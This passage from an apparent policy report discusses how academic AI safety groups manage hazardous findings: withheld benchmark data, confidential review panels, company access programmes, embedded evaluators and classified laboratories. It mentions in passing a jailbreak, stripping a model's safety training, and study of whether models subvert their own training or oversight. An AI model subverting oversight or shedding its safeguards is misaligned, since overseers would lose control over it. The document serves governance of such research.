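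The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a 2024 benchmark of more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, developed by researchers led by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). They removed the most sensitive questions and published the rest, so anyone can run the test or criticise a question. Filtering also makes a high score less informative, because the remaining questions measure knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and a model could answer them well without being able to help much with a weapon.

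WMDP also has a withheld part. Its makers assembled collections of biology papers to test "unlearning", training that tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers request these collections through a form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, which requires the applicant's name and institutions and a list of every collaborator who may see the data. It forbids passing the data to anyone else without permission.

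No expert committee could meet on that timetable, so the vetting must be light. Light vetting seems reasonable for a collection of papers, which mostly saves an attacker the trouble of searching, but it would not be enough for finding B's weights or answer key. The requirement to list collaborators is good at any level of danger, because professors often request access for students the custodian never hears about.

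### Conference rules on withheld evidence

A paper with withheld materials still has to convince reviewers. Security conferences have moved towards making authors explain what they withhold. Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the largest, has expected authors to share their code and data by default and to justify any exceptions in the paper. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors what safeguards they used when releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse.

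These rules make authors give reasons, but authors can easily claim that their prompts are dangerous, and a reviewer who can't see the material has little way to test the claim. The rules also don't settle how much readers should trust a result that nobody outside the group has checked.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. A paper about image recognition usually comes with code and a public test set, while the claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may rest on a paragraph of prose. Under their May 2026 proposal, NeurIPS authors would list every safety claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

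| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the group | Background only, and never a claim that a model is safe to release |

The restricted tier is the most original part. Authors could still keep evidence entirely secret, but they would have to weaken any claims that relied on it. A paper whose main result depended on secret evidence would not be suitable for the conference as an empirical safety paper. These rules give authors a reason to let someone examine their evidence.

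For most controlled claims, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence on a secure system run by a national AI safety institute, an independent evaluator or a university laboratory. It would then write a public statement of 200 to 500 words for the published paper. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, about a model's answers on biological and other weapons, the panel finds the main claim adequately supported but notes a problem that a reader of the public summary could not have spotted. The AI system grading the answers disagreed with human graders about 8% of the time, and the paper's authors had not allowed for this in their calculation.

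The proposal deals with some obvious objections. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received money from the authors' organisation in the past two. The secure host would know who the authors were, but the panel would receive an anonymous package. Staff would log every access, and nobody could keep a local copy. The conference could reject a paper outright if its authors asked for controlled review without a good-faith reason.

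Capacity is harder to solve. The first trial would cover at most five papers a year and take 200 to 300 hours of panel time, or 40 to 60 hours per paper. NeurIPS receives tens of thousands of submissions. Even if very few needed the full panel, most would need a lighter route, such as review by one specialist, and under the proposal evidence about weapons or cyberattacks could not take that route at first. Putting foreign experts on the panel could also raise the export question for withheld materials.

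The scope is unclear, which affects finding B. One rule covers only papers that argue a model is safe enough, adequately protected or ready for release, and leaves out plain test scores. Another covers any paper that reports an evaluation of help with biological weapons, whatever its conclusion. The group's paper would report a virology score and warn of danger, so only the second rule would cover it. The second rule is better because researchers can exaggerate danger as easily as a company can exaggerate safety, and an alarming score from a secret test also influences governments.

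A confidential review panel can decide whether the evidence supports the claim, but its review can't replace replication. Mistakes often come to light only when other researchers try to build on the work, which they can't do without seeing the materials. For a hazardous finding, though, a panel's statement is much better than the usual alternative, which is taking the authors' word.

### Applying to use a company's restricted model

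Academics also have to apply for structured access themselves when a company decides who may use a model it considers too dangerous for general release. To use that model, the professor who controls access to the weights from finding B has to accept whatever terms the company offers.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends that developers match their controls to a tool's risk and to the type of access a user wants, while keeping access equitable. Some companies already vet users in biology. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions trusted-user programmes at OpenAI for GPT-Rosalind and at Anthropic for Claude Science. OpenAI has a similar programme for security researchers. Anthropic has limited Mythos to approved organisations, which numbered about 200 after it expanded the programme.

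A university safety group does not fit easily into such programmes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and people defending computer systems. A professor who studies why safeguards fail may not belong to any of these groups. RUSI also objects that each company makes up its own rules, and asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and how someone denied access can appeal. Some security researchers with access told others in the field that they don't fully understand what kind they have.

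Even a government agency can wait months for access to a restricted model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic in late May 2026. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the two sides negotiated for months over the nature and scope of the access, and the American export order of June interrupted the talks. ENISA eventually got Mythos 5, for defensive use only, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that the British institute that tests models had not received 5.1 either.

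The European Commission lobbied for ENISA, but a professor has no comparable advocate. The terms ENISA accepted would also cause a safety group particular trouble. A rule limiting use to defence might not permit researchers to attack the model's own safeguards, which is the group's job. A result from Mythos 5 might not hold for 5.1, and nobody without access could check it on either version. When the company withdraws the old version, the experiment may be impossible to repeat.

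This kind of programme also suits universities poorly. A company that approves an organisation expects it to control who uses the model, but a university has thousands of members whose affiliations change. If the company admits only certain nationalities, a professor may have to exclude a foreign student, which many universities forbid. The company can also usually read the logs, which is sensible protection against misuse but lets it watch the work of a group investigating the company's failures.

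Before applying, the professor should therefore ask the company to agree in writing to let the group test the safeguards, give named students access, give notice before it retires the version under study, and let the group publish without its approval. If the company won't agree to the last of these, the group would do better to study a model it can run itself. The EU may eventually provide another route. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform that they hope to have ready by the end of 2026.

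### Structured access for finding B

Finding B suits structured access because no patch is coming and some of its parts are much more dangerous than others. The group could divide the parts as follows.

| Part of finding B | Who may use it | How | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, test design and harmless sample questions | Everyone | In the paper | No restriction |
| Method of removing the safeguards | Everyone, if it is a standard technique | In the paper, without the code | No restriction |
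| Training code | Reviewers and approved replicators | Inspection on the custodian's machine | When equivalent code is public |
| Virology questions and answers | Outsiders submit a model and receive a score | A biosecurity nonprofit runs the test | Yearly review, question by question |
| Modified weights | A few approved researchers | Questions sent to a hosted copy | Deletion after two years |

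Standard techniques for stripping safeguards are already public. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. If the group has only applied such a technique, describing it adds little to what is already known and lets a sceptic make a comparable model. If the group has invented a much cheaper or more thorough method, the method is itself a hazardous finding and should be placed further down the table, with the code.

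The group has to publish the score in its paper because few others will measure it. Toh and Jain point out that a developer tests the model it releases, and those results may not apply to altered copies made by others. A developer can truthfully report that its model refuses dangerous virology questions while a copy with the safeguards removed answers them well. The developer and governments would learn from the group's result how much capability the original's safeguards were concealing.

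The professor should not be the custodian, because someone whose reputation depends on the result has a reason to refuse critics access, and may also change jobs. A biosecurity nonprofit such as IBBIS or SecureBio is better placed to judge requests about virology, but it would have to agree, and the group can't offer it an endowment like Microsoft's. The group should include the cost of custody in its next grant application and keep the scheme small enough for the money to last. Many funders could pay to host one model for two years, but not indefinitely.

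If the researcher in Zurich doubted the score and asked for the weights, the custodian would confirm the researcher's identity with the university there, using contact details it had found independently. It would also ask who else would take part and check whether export controls applied. It could then offer thirty days of hosted access, long enough for the researcher to put their own questions to the model and see whether the answers were as good as the paper claimed. The custodian would log each question and answer, and a virologist would read a sample every week. If the researcher began asking how to grow a listed virus in bulk, the custodian could end access that day.

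The researcher might still object that checking the model is not the same as checking the test. The custodian could let a virologist whom the researcher trusts read the group's questions on site and report publicly on their quality without quoting them. This is slower than emailing a file, and some honest critics will give up. The group should accept these drawbacks to protect the answer key, but it should not restrict access to anything harmless, since a reader who meets needless obstacles will reasonably wonder what the group is hiding.

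Applicants who are refused should be given reasons and be able to appeal to someone outside the group, as at IBBIS. The custodian should also publish how many people applied each year, how many it approved, and how long they waited. Those figures would show whether applicants can get access in practice and help other universities decide whether to copy the scheme.

The group keeps the weights for only two years because the risk of storing them continues while the benefit shrinks. By then other researchers will have had time to check the paper, and newer open-weight models will probably have made this one uninteresting. At the start, the group can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about their contents, so that anyone who examines the model can confirm it is the one in the paper. If somebody needs the model after its deletion, an approved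 researcher can rebuild something close to it from the public original and the stored code.

If no custodian will take the weights and the department has nowhere secure to keep them, the group should delete them as soon as reviewers have finished with the paper, because keeping a stripped model on a graduate student's laptop protects nobody. Deleting the weights would make the score harder to check, but the paper would still contain enough information for a determined researcher to try.

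## Doing the work off campus

A department with nowhere secure to store finding B's weights could hand them to a laboratory set up for secret work, and the professor could work there too. Possible hosts include laboratories that universities run separately from their departments, national laboratories, government AI institutes and, since the autumn of 2026, AI companies. Every host has some say over who joins the work and what the researchers publish, but some have far more than others.

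### University-run laboratories

MIT has run Lincoln Laboratory, outside Boston, since 1951, when the Air Force wanted help with air defence. The laboratory is a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), so the Defense Department pays for it under a long-term contract while MIT employs the staff. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute is also an FFRDC. Johns Hopkins runs the much larger Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland under a similar arrangement, with the Navy as its main sponsor. That laboratory is not formally an FFRDC, so the special export rule for FFRDC reviews does not cover it.

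Researchers at a university-run laboratory do not necessarily have the academic freedom they would have on campus. Most technical jobs at Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory require a security clearance, and therefore American citizenship. Researchers there publish a good deal, but the laboratory checks each paper first and the sponsor usually has to approve its release. University officers oversee the management, but the sponsor largely decides what the laboratory works on.

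The Software Engineering Institute would suit an AI safety group best. It does more unclassified work, and it houses the CERT Coordination Center, which could help the group with disclosure.

### National laboratories and government institutes

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and outside contractors run nearly all of them. Some do mostly open science and host many foreign researchers. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, is much more closed. Since 2025, federal law has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic parts of the weapons laboratories.

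These laboratories can do some AI safety work that a campus can't lawfully do. Only someone cleared to know nuclear secrets can judge whether a chatbot has revealed one. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models for this kind of knowledge since 2024.

Government AI institutes do work that is much closer to the hypothetical group's. The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test companies' models. A federal agency can take on a professor for up to two years, and extend the assignment for two more, while the university remains the employer. The agency still decides what the professor may publish about its work. Officials can also change an institute's priorities, so a professor should ask what happens to an unfinished study if they do.

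### Evaluators inside companies

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for months, and the danger can depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo says final tests could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

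In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's staff see the material and publish their conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not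 reveal what Anthropic removed.

That last right matters because readers learn that something is missing and whether the people who saw it objected, which is more than they learn from most redacted documents.

OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter stay of six weeks on site to review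 the company's internal alignment tests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot program much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Both points seem right. The companies also choose whom to invite, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

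All of OpenAI's assessors are specialist evaluators, so a professor would probably join one of their teams. A placement would suit work like finding A, because the researcher could see why the safeguard failed and work near the people who can repair it, but it would help much less with finding B.

| Host | Who employs the researcher | Who may take part | Who controls publication | Who oversees the work |
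|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-run laboratory | The university, outside its departments | Mostly US citizens | The laboratory and its sponsor | The sponsor and university officers |
| National laboratory | Usually the contractor that runs it | Varies; mostly cleared US citizens at weapons laboratories | The laboratory and the Energy Department | The Energy Department |
| Government AI institute | The government, or the university during a loan | People who pass official vetting | The institute | Government officials |
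| Anthropic, on METR's terms | The evaluator | The evaluator's approved team | The evaluator, subject to narrow redactions | The evaluator |
| OpenAI, on the pilot's terms | The evaluator | The evaluator's approved team | The evaluator, subject to redactions and requests for delay | The evaluator, within a scope agreed with OpenAI |

### How a professor moves

A professor can work at a company part-time as a consultant, which many universities allow for about a day a week, or full-time while on leave. Six weeks could fit into a summer, but four months would take most of a semester. Someone else then has to supervise the professor's students, or the professor has to advise them without discussing half of what he or she is working on.

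Classified work also requires a clearance, and a laboratory or agency must sponsor the application. Investigators then look into the applicant's finances, travel and foreign contacts, which often takes many months. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the classified information they need for their job.

The host supplies the computers. Classified files have to stay on approved machines in approved rooms, and a professor who emails one to a campus account commits a security violation, even if the contents are harmless. Unclassified but hazardous files should also stay on the host's network, because copying them to campus systems would defeat the purpose of moving the work.

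The professor can bring back published work, anything the host has cleared for release, and general skill. It is harder to keep confidential knowledge separate from work on campus. Suppose the professor learns at the laboratory why a safeguard fails, and a student on campus then independently starts to work out the same thing. Either encouraging the student or steering them away might reveal the secret. Before starting at the laboratory, the professor should deposit a dated record of what the campus group already knows, so that nobody can later claim the group's own results came from the laboratory.

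Most of the students will stay behind. The two foreign students generally can't get clearances. The American student might get one through an internship, but the wait would take up a good part of the doctorate, and classified results couldn't go into the thesis. A host with unclassified work might take all three if its sponsor agreed.

Researchers who stay on campus can often replace the hazardous subject with a harmless one. A student who wants to know why safety training fails could train a model to refuse questions about cookery and then study how to make it answer, which would require no special security. The result might not carry over exactly to virology, but the student could publish all of it, and the professor could test the method on dangerous material elsewhere.

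### Willow Run

The University of Michigan tried for a quarter of a century to keep classified research separate from its campus. Joy Rohde, who teaches public policy and history there, describes this effort in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026). During the Second World War, faculty did classified research in their campus laboratories. In 1946 the university moved this research to Willow Run, a former bomber factory about 15 miles from Ann Arbor, which it had bought from the government for a dollar.

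Willow Run Laboratories was thoroughly separated from the campus. It worked only on defence, mostly on large classified contracts from the Air Force, the Army and the Navy, and its staff could not join the faculty. It helped develop the BOMARC missile and equipment for finding people and vehicles on a battlefield. University officials with clearances sat on a committee that reviewed the contracts and the results.

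The distance became a problem almost immediately. In 1949 the director complained that the laboratories contributed nothing to education. Faculty members had little interest in the laboratories' applied work, morale was low, and staff kept leaving. In the 1950s a committee of science and engineering professors could not "agree on any basic justification" for the university to run the laboratories. It considered ending the relationship but decided that the university would lose too much money. One contract, for battlefield surveillance, was worth $9 million in 1959 alone.

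The committee proposed bringing the laboratories closer to the campus instead. Michigan offered a few joint appointments and set aside $250,000 from the surveillance contract for basic research by faculty. Psychologists, philosophers and others then described their work on thinking and logic as relevant to combat surveillance, a practice defence officials called "painting projects blue".

Opposition grew during the Vietnam War, when Willow Run's staff travelled to Vietnam and Thailand to help the armed forces use their sensors. In 1968 the university banned research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people. It also barred contracts that required outside approval before publication, unless the research would contribute significantly to knowledge. In 1972 the regents, who govern the university, ended its connection with the laboratories.

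Rohde concludes that keeping the laboratories at a distance failed, and that later drawing them in failed too. That is fair, but an unpopular war and the purpose of the weapons contributed as much as secrecy did. A laboratory that kept dangerous AI models away from criminals might have an easier time. It would still face the problem from 1949, that capable researchers don't much like working where their colleagues can't see their work.

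### How Stanford and MIT let their laboratories go

Stanford and MIT separated from large military laboratories at about the same time. The Stanford Research Institute, which Stanford's trustees had founded in 1946, did contract research for companies and the armed forces. In April 1969 students occupied a campus electronics laboratory for nine days to protest military research. Many of them wanted the university to take closer control of the institute and stop its war work. The trustees instead made it independent in 1970. It kept its military contracts, and Stanford no longer had any say over them.

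MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. After protests in 1969, a review panel recommended that MIT keep the laboratory and move it towards civilian research, but too few civilian sponsors funded this. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory but announced in 1970 that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory. In 1973 the Instrumentation Laboratory became an independent company, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which still works on missile guidance.

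Separating the laboratories from Stanford and MIT ended the argument on each campus but did not stop the research. The Stanford protesters arguably understood this better than the trustees did, since a university can only set rules for a laboratory it still controls. The failed attempt to convert the MIT laboratory shows that a university may have little control even over its own laboratory when one customer provides most of the funding.

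### Michigan and Los Alamos

Michigan is now returning to the arrangement it ended in 1972. The university and Los Alamos plan to build a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township, a few miles from Ann Arbor. Michigan also considered putting it at Willow Run. According to News From The States, the building would have almost 300,000 square feet, including about 50,000 for the university's unclassified research. Rohde puts the university's share at 15% and Los Alamos's at 85%.

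In The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*, Steven Ceccio, the engineering professor who leads the project, argues that Michigan's researchers need more computing power to study cancer treatments, floods and new materials. The demand is real, since a recent doctoral graduate quoted in The University Record's *Students get answers on U-M's Los Alamos partnership during town hall* had needed outside computers to build a molecular AI model. The university would have tried to build on campus, but no site there had enough electricity. Public projects would run on the university's side of the facility and classified ones on Los Alamos's side. Los Alamos would also open a satellite campus in Ann Arbor for scientists working on public projects, and the first joint faculty appointment is in power grid reliability. Ceccio counts 1,985 papers that researchers at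 the two institutions have written together since 1973.

In July 2026 the university's president, Domenico Grasso, and the director of Los Alamos wrote to their local congresswoman. Grasso (2026) promised that nobody would make or store nuclear weapons at the site, but acknowledged that the laboratory's computing there could serve its "core mission of providing nuclear deterrence options".

Rohde published the critique a month later, arguing that classified weapons research will dominate the centre, that the money will draw computing research towards weapons problems, and that secrecy will make collaboration harder, especially with foreigners. Some of this is prediction, but the comparison with Willow Run's oversight is more damaging because it rests on what officials themselves say. At Willow Run, university officials with security clearances at least read the contracts, whereas Michigan's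 officials admit that they will probably not know what Los Alamos does in its part of the new building.

The university also faces financial risk. By Rohde's figures, it must raise $850 million, compared with $300 million from Los Alamos and $100 million from the state. *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* (Gault, 2026) reports that the regents approved construction by 7 votes to 1 on 19 November 2026. But Los Alamos had not committed any money, and a laboratory spokesperson told Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, that the classified centre was not in the government's future budget plans. The university has therefore agreed to build for a tenant that may not come, which gives Los Alamos a strong position in negotiations over secrecy.

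Paul Brown, the regent who voted no, objected mainly to how little the University of Michigan had consulted the neighbours. Samilton (2026) reports in *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* that the university is exempt from local zoning rules and that the township says it will sue.

In April 2026, the faculty voted to reject collaboration with the Senior Service College Fellowship, a Defense Department programme. The University Senate's *University Senate Meeting April 27, 2026 Motions Vote Results* (2026) records 1,440 votes to 413, and about 30% of members took part. Such resolutions are only advisory, as the university's *Faculty Senate passes nine resolutions on wide range of topics* said about an earlier set. The result suggests unease about military ties, but the Los Alamos project was not on the ballot, so the result is not a vote against it.

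Even if the centre opens on schedule in 2031, it may not help a group that has finding B. The university's side is for unclassified research, and Los Alamos controls the other side. The group needs a locked room, an isolated computer and someone to read the logs, which a university could provide for a tiny fraction of the centre's price.

### Whether separation is worth it

A guarded laboratory is a safer place for finding B's weights than a department where anyone can walk in. It can also lawfully give researchers material no campus could hold, such as intelligence about how real attackers use AI. If the hazardous work happens elsewhere, everyone on campus can keep publishing and admitting whom they like. The MIT committee relied on this arrangement in 2002, when it kept the campus open but accepted that secret research had a place at Lincoln Laboratory.

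Even a guarded secret can leak, though. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. Somebody obtained the agency's attack tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The agency had warned Microsoft by then, but many organisations had not installed the patch.

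The most serious drawback of handing a finding to the government, as that case also shows, is that the people who could act on it may never hear of it. A defence sponsor may prefer to keep an effective jailbreak for its own use. Even a sponsor with no such plans can't simply tell a foreign DNA synthesis company about a classified virology result. The problem comes from an organization's mission rather than its location, since the CERT Coordination Center is inside a Defense Department laboratory and routinely publishes flaws.

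The group would lose at least two of its five members to nationality rules, and the wider field would lose more, because people on temporary visas earn over half of American doctorates in computer science. The remaining researchers would have fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes. A cleared review committee like Willow Run's would help, but that committee didn't stop the university from keeping the laboratories for their income.

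A professor should therefore leave only for work that needs secrets or physical security the campus can't provide, and should agree with the host before moving on what will be released. For finding B, the agreement could commit the host to release the score by a fixed date and to warn the synthesis companies sooner. If the host refuses, the professor learns something about how it would treat later findings. Even if the host agrees, its sponsor could later change policy, so the group should keep its right to publish whatever it found before the move.

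### When the finding is already on campus

Moving work off campus is harder in a hurry than when it is planned ahead. Finding A was unexpected, and by the time anyone suggests moving it, the prompts may be on five people's laptops and in a shared folder, an automatic backup and a chat history. The group can send the laboratory a copy and delete the rest, but the students will still remember how the jailbreak works.

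Moving finding A off campus would achieve little anyway, because the developer could have a patch ready before a host had signed a contract, let alone before a professor had received a clearance. The group would do better to restrict access to the prompts on campus and follow the disclosure timetable.

Finding B's weights will stay dangerous for longer, so transferring them could be worth the trouble. The professor needs the research office's agreement, because universities usually own the data from research grants, and the host needs a sponsor willing to pay for the work. Until the transfer, the group needs somewhere to keep the weights, perhaps an encrypted disk in a safe that takes two people to open.

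Moving the weights does not make the earlier research secret. In general the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it, so it normally could not classify what the group found on its own. There are exceptions for nuclear weapons information and for patent applications, on which the government can impose secrecy orders like the one George Davida received. The sponsor may, however, classify results that the professor later produces at the laboratory under a government contract.

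The group should therefore keep an unchanged, dated copy of the model, the test questions and its notes from before the transfer. The students' theses may depend on being able to distinguish the model they built in January from one the professor improves at the laboratory in April. The students can still write about their own part, leaving out the dangerous details, while the professor continues with a version they will never see.

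## Whether the exclusion for open research should be narrowed

Several House committee reports since 2023 argue that China exploits the openness of American research, and some of their proposals would narrow the exclusion. University associations want to keep it and want classification to be the government's only way to restrict fundamental research. A compromise would also keep the exclusion but let researchers withhold a dangerous result and share it with a few people without bringing it under export controls.

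The dispute is mostly about China, but a hazardous AI finding is dangerous no matter who has it. Neither side's proposals deal well with such a finding.

### Classification as the only control

Defenders of NSDD-189 fear that any category between open and classified research would spread, because officials can apply a vague label more easily than they can justify classification.

The US has restricted unclassified research before. After the September 11 attacks, a growing number of research projects were labeled "sensitive but unclassified", which limited what researchers could publish and which foreigners could take part. FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reports that the Pentagon told its agencies in June 2008 to stop restricting unclassified fundamental research unless a statute, regulation or executive order required it.

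JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, has studied the question twice for the National Science Foundation (NSF). JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) drew on classified and public evidence about China. It identified real problems, including collaborations in which China gave little back and researchers who hid foreign commitments, but found that the scale and scope of the problem "remain poorly defined".

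JASON concluded that universities could handle many of these problems as breaches of research integrity. It wanted them to treat a failure to disclose foreign commitments much like scientific misconduct. It also advised the NSF to support reaffirming NSDD-189 and to discourage new kinds of "controlled unclassified information", a label for material the government protects even though it is not secret. AAU, an association of leading research universities, welcomed the report.

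The second study, JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), again found the principles of NSDD-189 valid but conceded more to the critics. It warned that China was directing fundamental research towards military needs and restricting the flow of information abroad, which could severely limit the benefits of working with Chinese institutions. It advised the NSF to examine individual projects rather than list whole fields, since two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks. A project counts as sensitive if releasing information about it could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security".

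Most sensitive projects would need only precautions such as training or better computer security, and would keep the exclusion. For a few "highly sensitive" projects, the NSF could bar certain people or require approval before researchers publish a paper or post software. JASON says these projects would lose the exclusion.

JASON compared these projects to the Corson panel's gray area, which President Reagan's directive had left out. The university association COGR published slides on the 2024 study that describe the 2019 findings as "still entirely relevant". Most of them are, but the 2024 study accepts a category between open and classified research that the 2019 study had tried to discourage. JASON could reply that it would now restrict single projects, and that it had earlier warned against restricting whole areas of research.

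JASON remained wary of its own controls. Researchers who hold controlled unclassified information must use computers that meet 110 security provisions, and some universities have said they will refuse grants with such conditions. Controls also slow research, so JASON thought they made most sense where the United States has a clear lead and can tolerate the delay. It doubted that controls would stop a rival state determined to get the information.

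### The case for narrowing the exclusion

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) calls NSDD-189 a solution to a 1980s technology transfer problem and wants the President to reform it. It argues that fundamental research at first meant mainly basic research and has since grown to cover applied work. That history is doubtful, because the directive's 1985 definition already included "basic and applied research".

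The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has a better argument, which is that a published paper leaves out much of what the researchers learned. Its 2024 report *CCP on the Quad*, which majority staff wrote with the House education committee, accepts that open research is the right policy for most fields. But it argues that in fields with military uses, such as AI and advanced materials, researchers also develop practical skills, and a Chinese partner who works with them acquires those skills too. Publishing the results later doesn't give everyone else the same skills.

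The committee also points to an inconsistency in the rules. An American company may need a licence to send certain technology to Tianjin University, which is on the Entity List, but an American professor can work with the university to develop more advanced technology as long as the research is fundamental.

The House Select Committee on the CCP found 8,829 papers from the previous decade that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. Of these, 695 were on AI and autonomy, and more than 2,000 had co-authors affiliated with China's defence research and industry. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, from September 2025, the committee counted about 1,400 papers published more recently, over half of them with defence-linked partners. Its report *From Ph.D. to PLA* concludes that labelling research "fundamental" "makes it more easily exploitable".

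The committee would bar federally funded researchers from working with China's military universities on anything, and with its wider defence industry on sensitive technologies. Because researchers keep their expertise after the funding ends, both bans would continue after a grant ended, but only for the subject of the grant. An earlier, bipartisan report by the committee went further in one respect by proposing that research institutions get a licence before using certain export-controlled items (Taylor, 2023).

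### What the government has done

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021. It requires people with significant influence over federally funded research to disclose foreign ties that could create a conflict of interest. The Biden administration kept it and told agencies to require research security programmes at universities that receive federal money. The memorandum is still the basis of federal policy. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, credits it with making American research more secure while keeping it open. The strategy's passage on research security doesn't mention NSDD-189.

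In November 2025 the White House science office asked the public how to protect sensitive technologies and dual-use research "while minimizing compliance burdens on researchers", according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). The request changed no rules. The office's August strategy promises common disclosure forms to reduce paperwork and, where appropriate, automated vetting of proposals.

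The Pentagon has gone furthest. In January 2026 it stopped awarding fundamental research grants to companies on its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will also check every award with security conditions each year, and at least a quarter of the rest. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* adds that the department's offices will share their risk reviews. These rules are in force, but the ban covers only companies that would receive the money, so it is much narrower than the select committee's proposed ban on collaboration.

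The Department of War later ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with listed foreign institutions and end the problematic ones. The universities had to report by 31 August 2026 to stay eligible for research funding.

Congress has been more reluctant. The select committee's chairman introduced the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. Universities opposed it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence act it passed in December 2025. Congress also rejected an amendment to that act that would have applied to Pentagon-funded research involving export-controlled items. The amendment would have required universities to track the researchers after they left and to tell the Commerce Department about any later work with listed foreign institutions.

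Two matching bills from September 2025, H.R. 5253 in the House and S. 2755 in the Senate, would stop universities from using federal money for fundamental research with listed institutions. The list would include any Chinese university that does work supporting national defence. AIP's *Protecting American Research and Talent Act of 2025* (2025) lists six Republican co-sponsors for the Senate bill and no Democrats. WTFVote's *Protecting American Research and Talent Act* (2025) showed the House bill still in committee in June 2026, and PolicySoup's page of the same title (2025) showed the Senate bill still in committee at the start of September. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

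The measures in force leave the exclusion unchanged. They attach conditions to federal money, so they hardly affect a group that pays for its research in other ways.

### Evidence of harm from openness and from restriction

The House committee's paper counts measure how often researchers worked together, but not what the United States lost. American co-authors also learn from joint work, and some Chinese authors would have got the same results without them. The committee writes only that Pentagon research "has likely been used to enable and strengthen the PLA", China's military.

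Its six case studies are better evidence. All six researchers took US federal money while also holding senior posts at Chinese research institutions, and at least five joined Chinese state programmes for recruiting foreign experts. One, an AI researcher, had received $30 million to $40 million in federal funding. These cases show that such transfers happen, but not how often, because the staff chose which cases to include.

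The strongest piece of evidence is in *Fox in the Henhouse*. The committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership with an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the documents, the partnership helped China develop new materials and technologies for advanced weapons. An institution may exaggerate the value of its own partnerships, but these documents are much stronger evidence than a co-authored paper.

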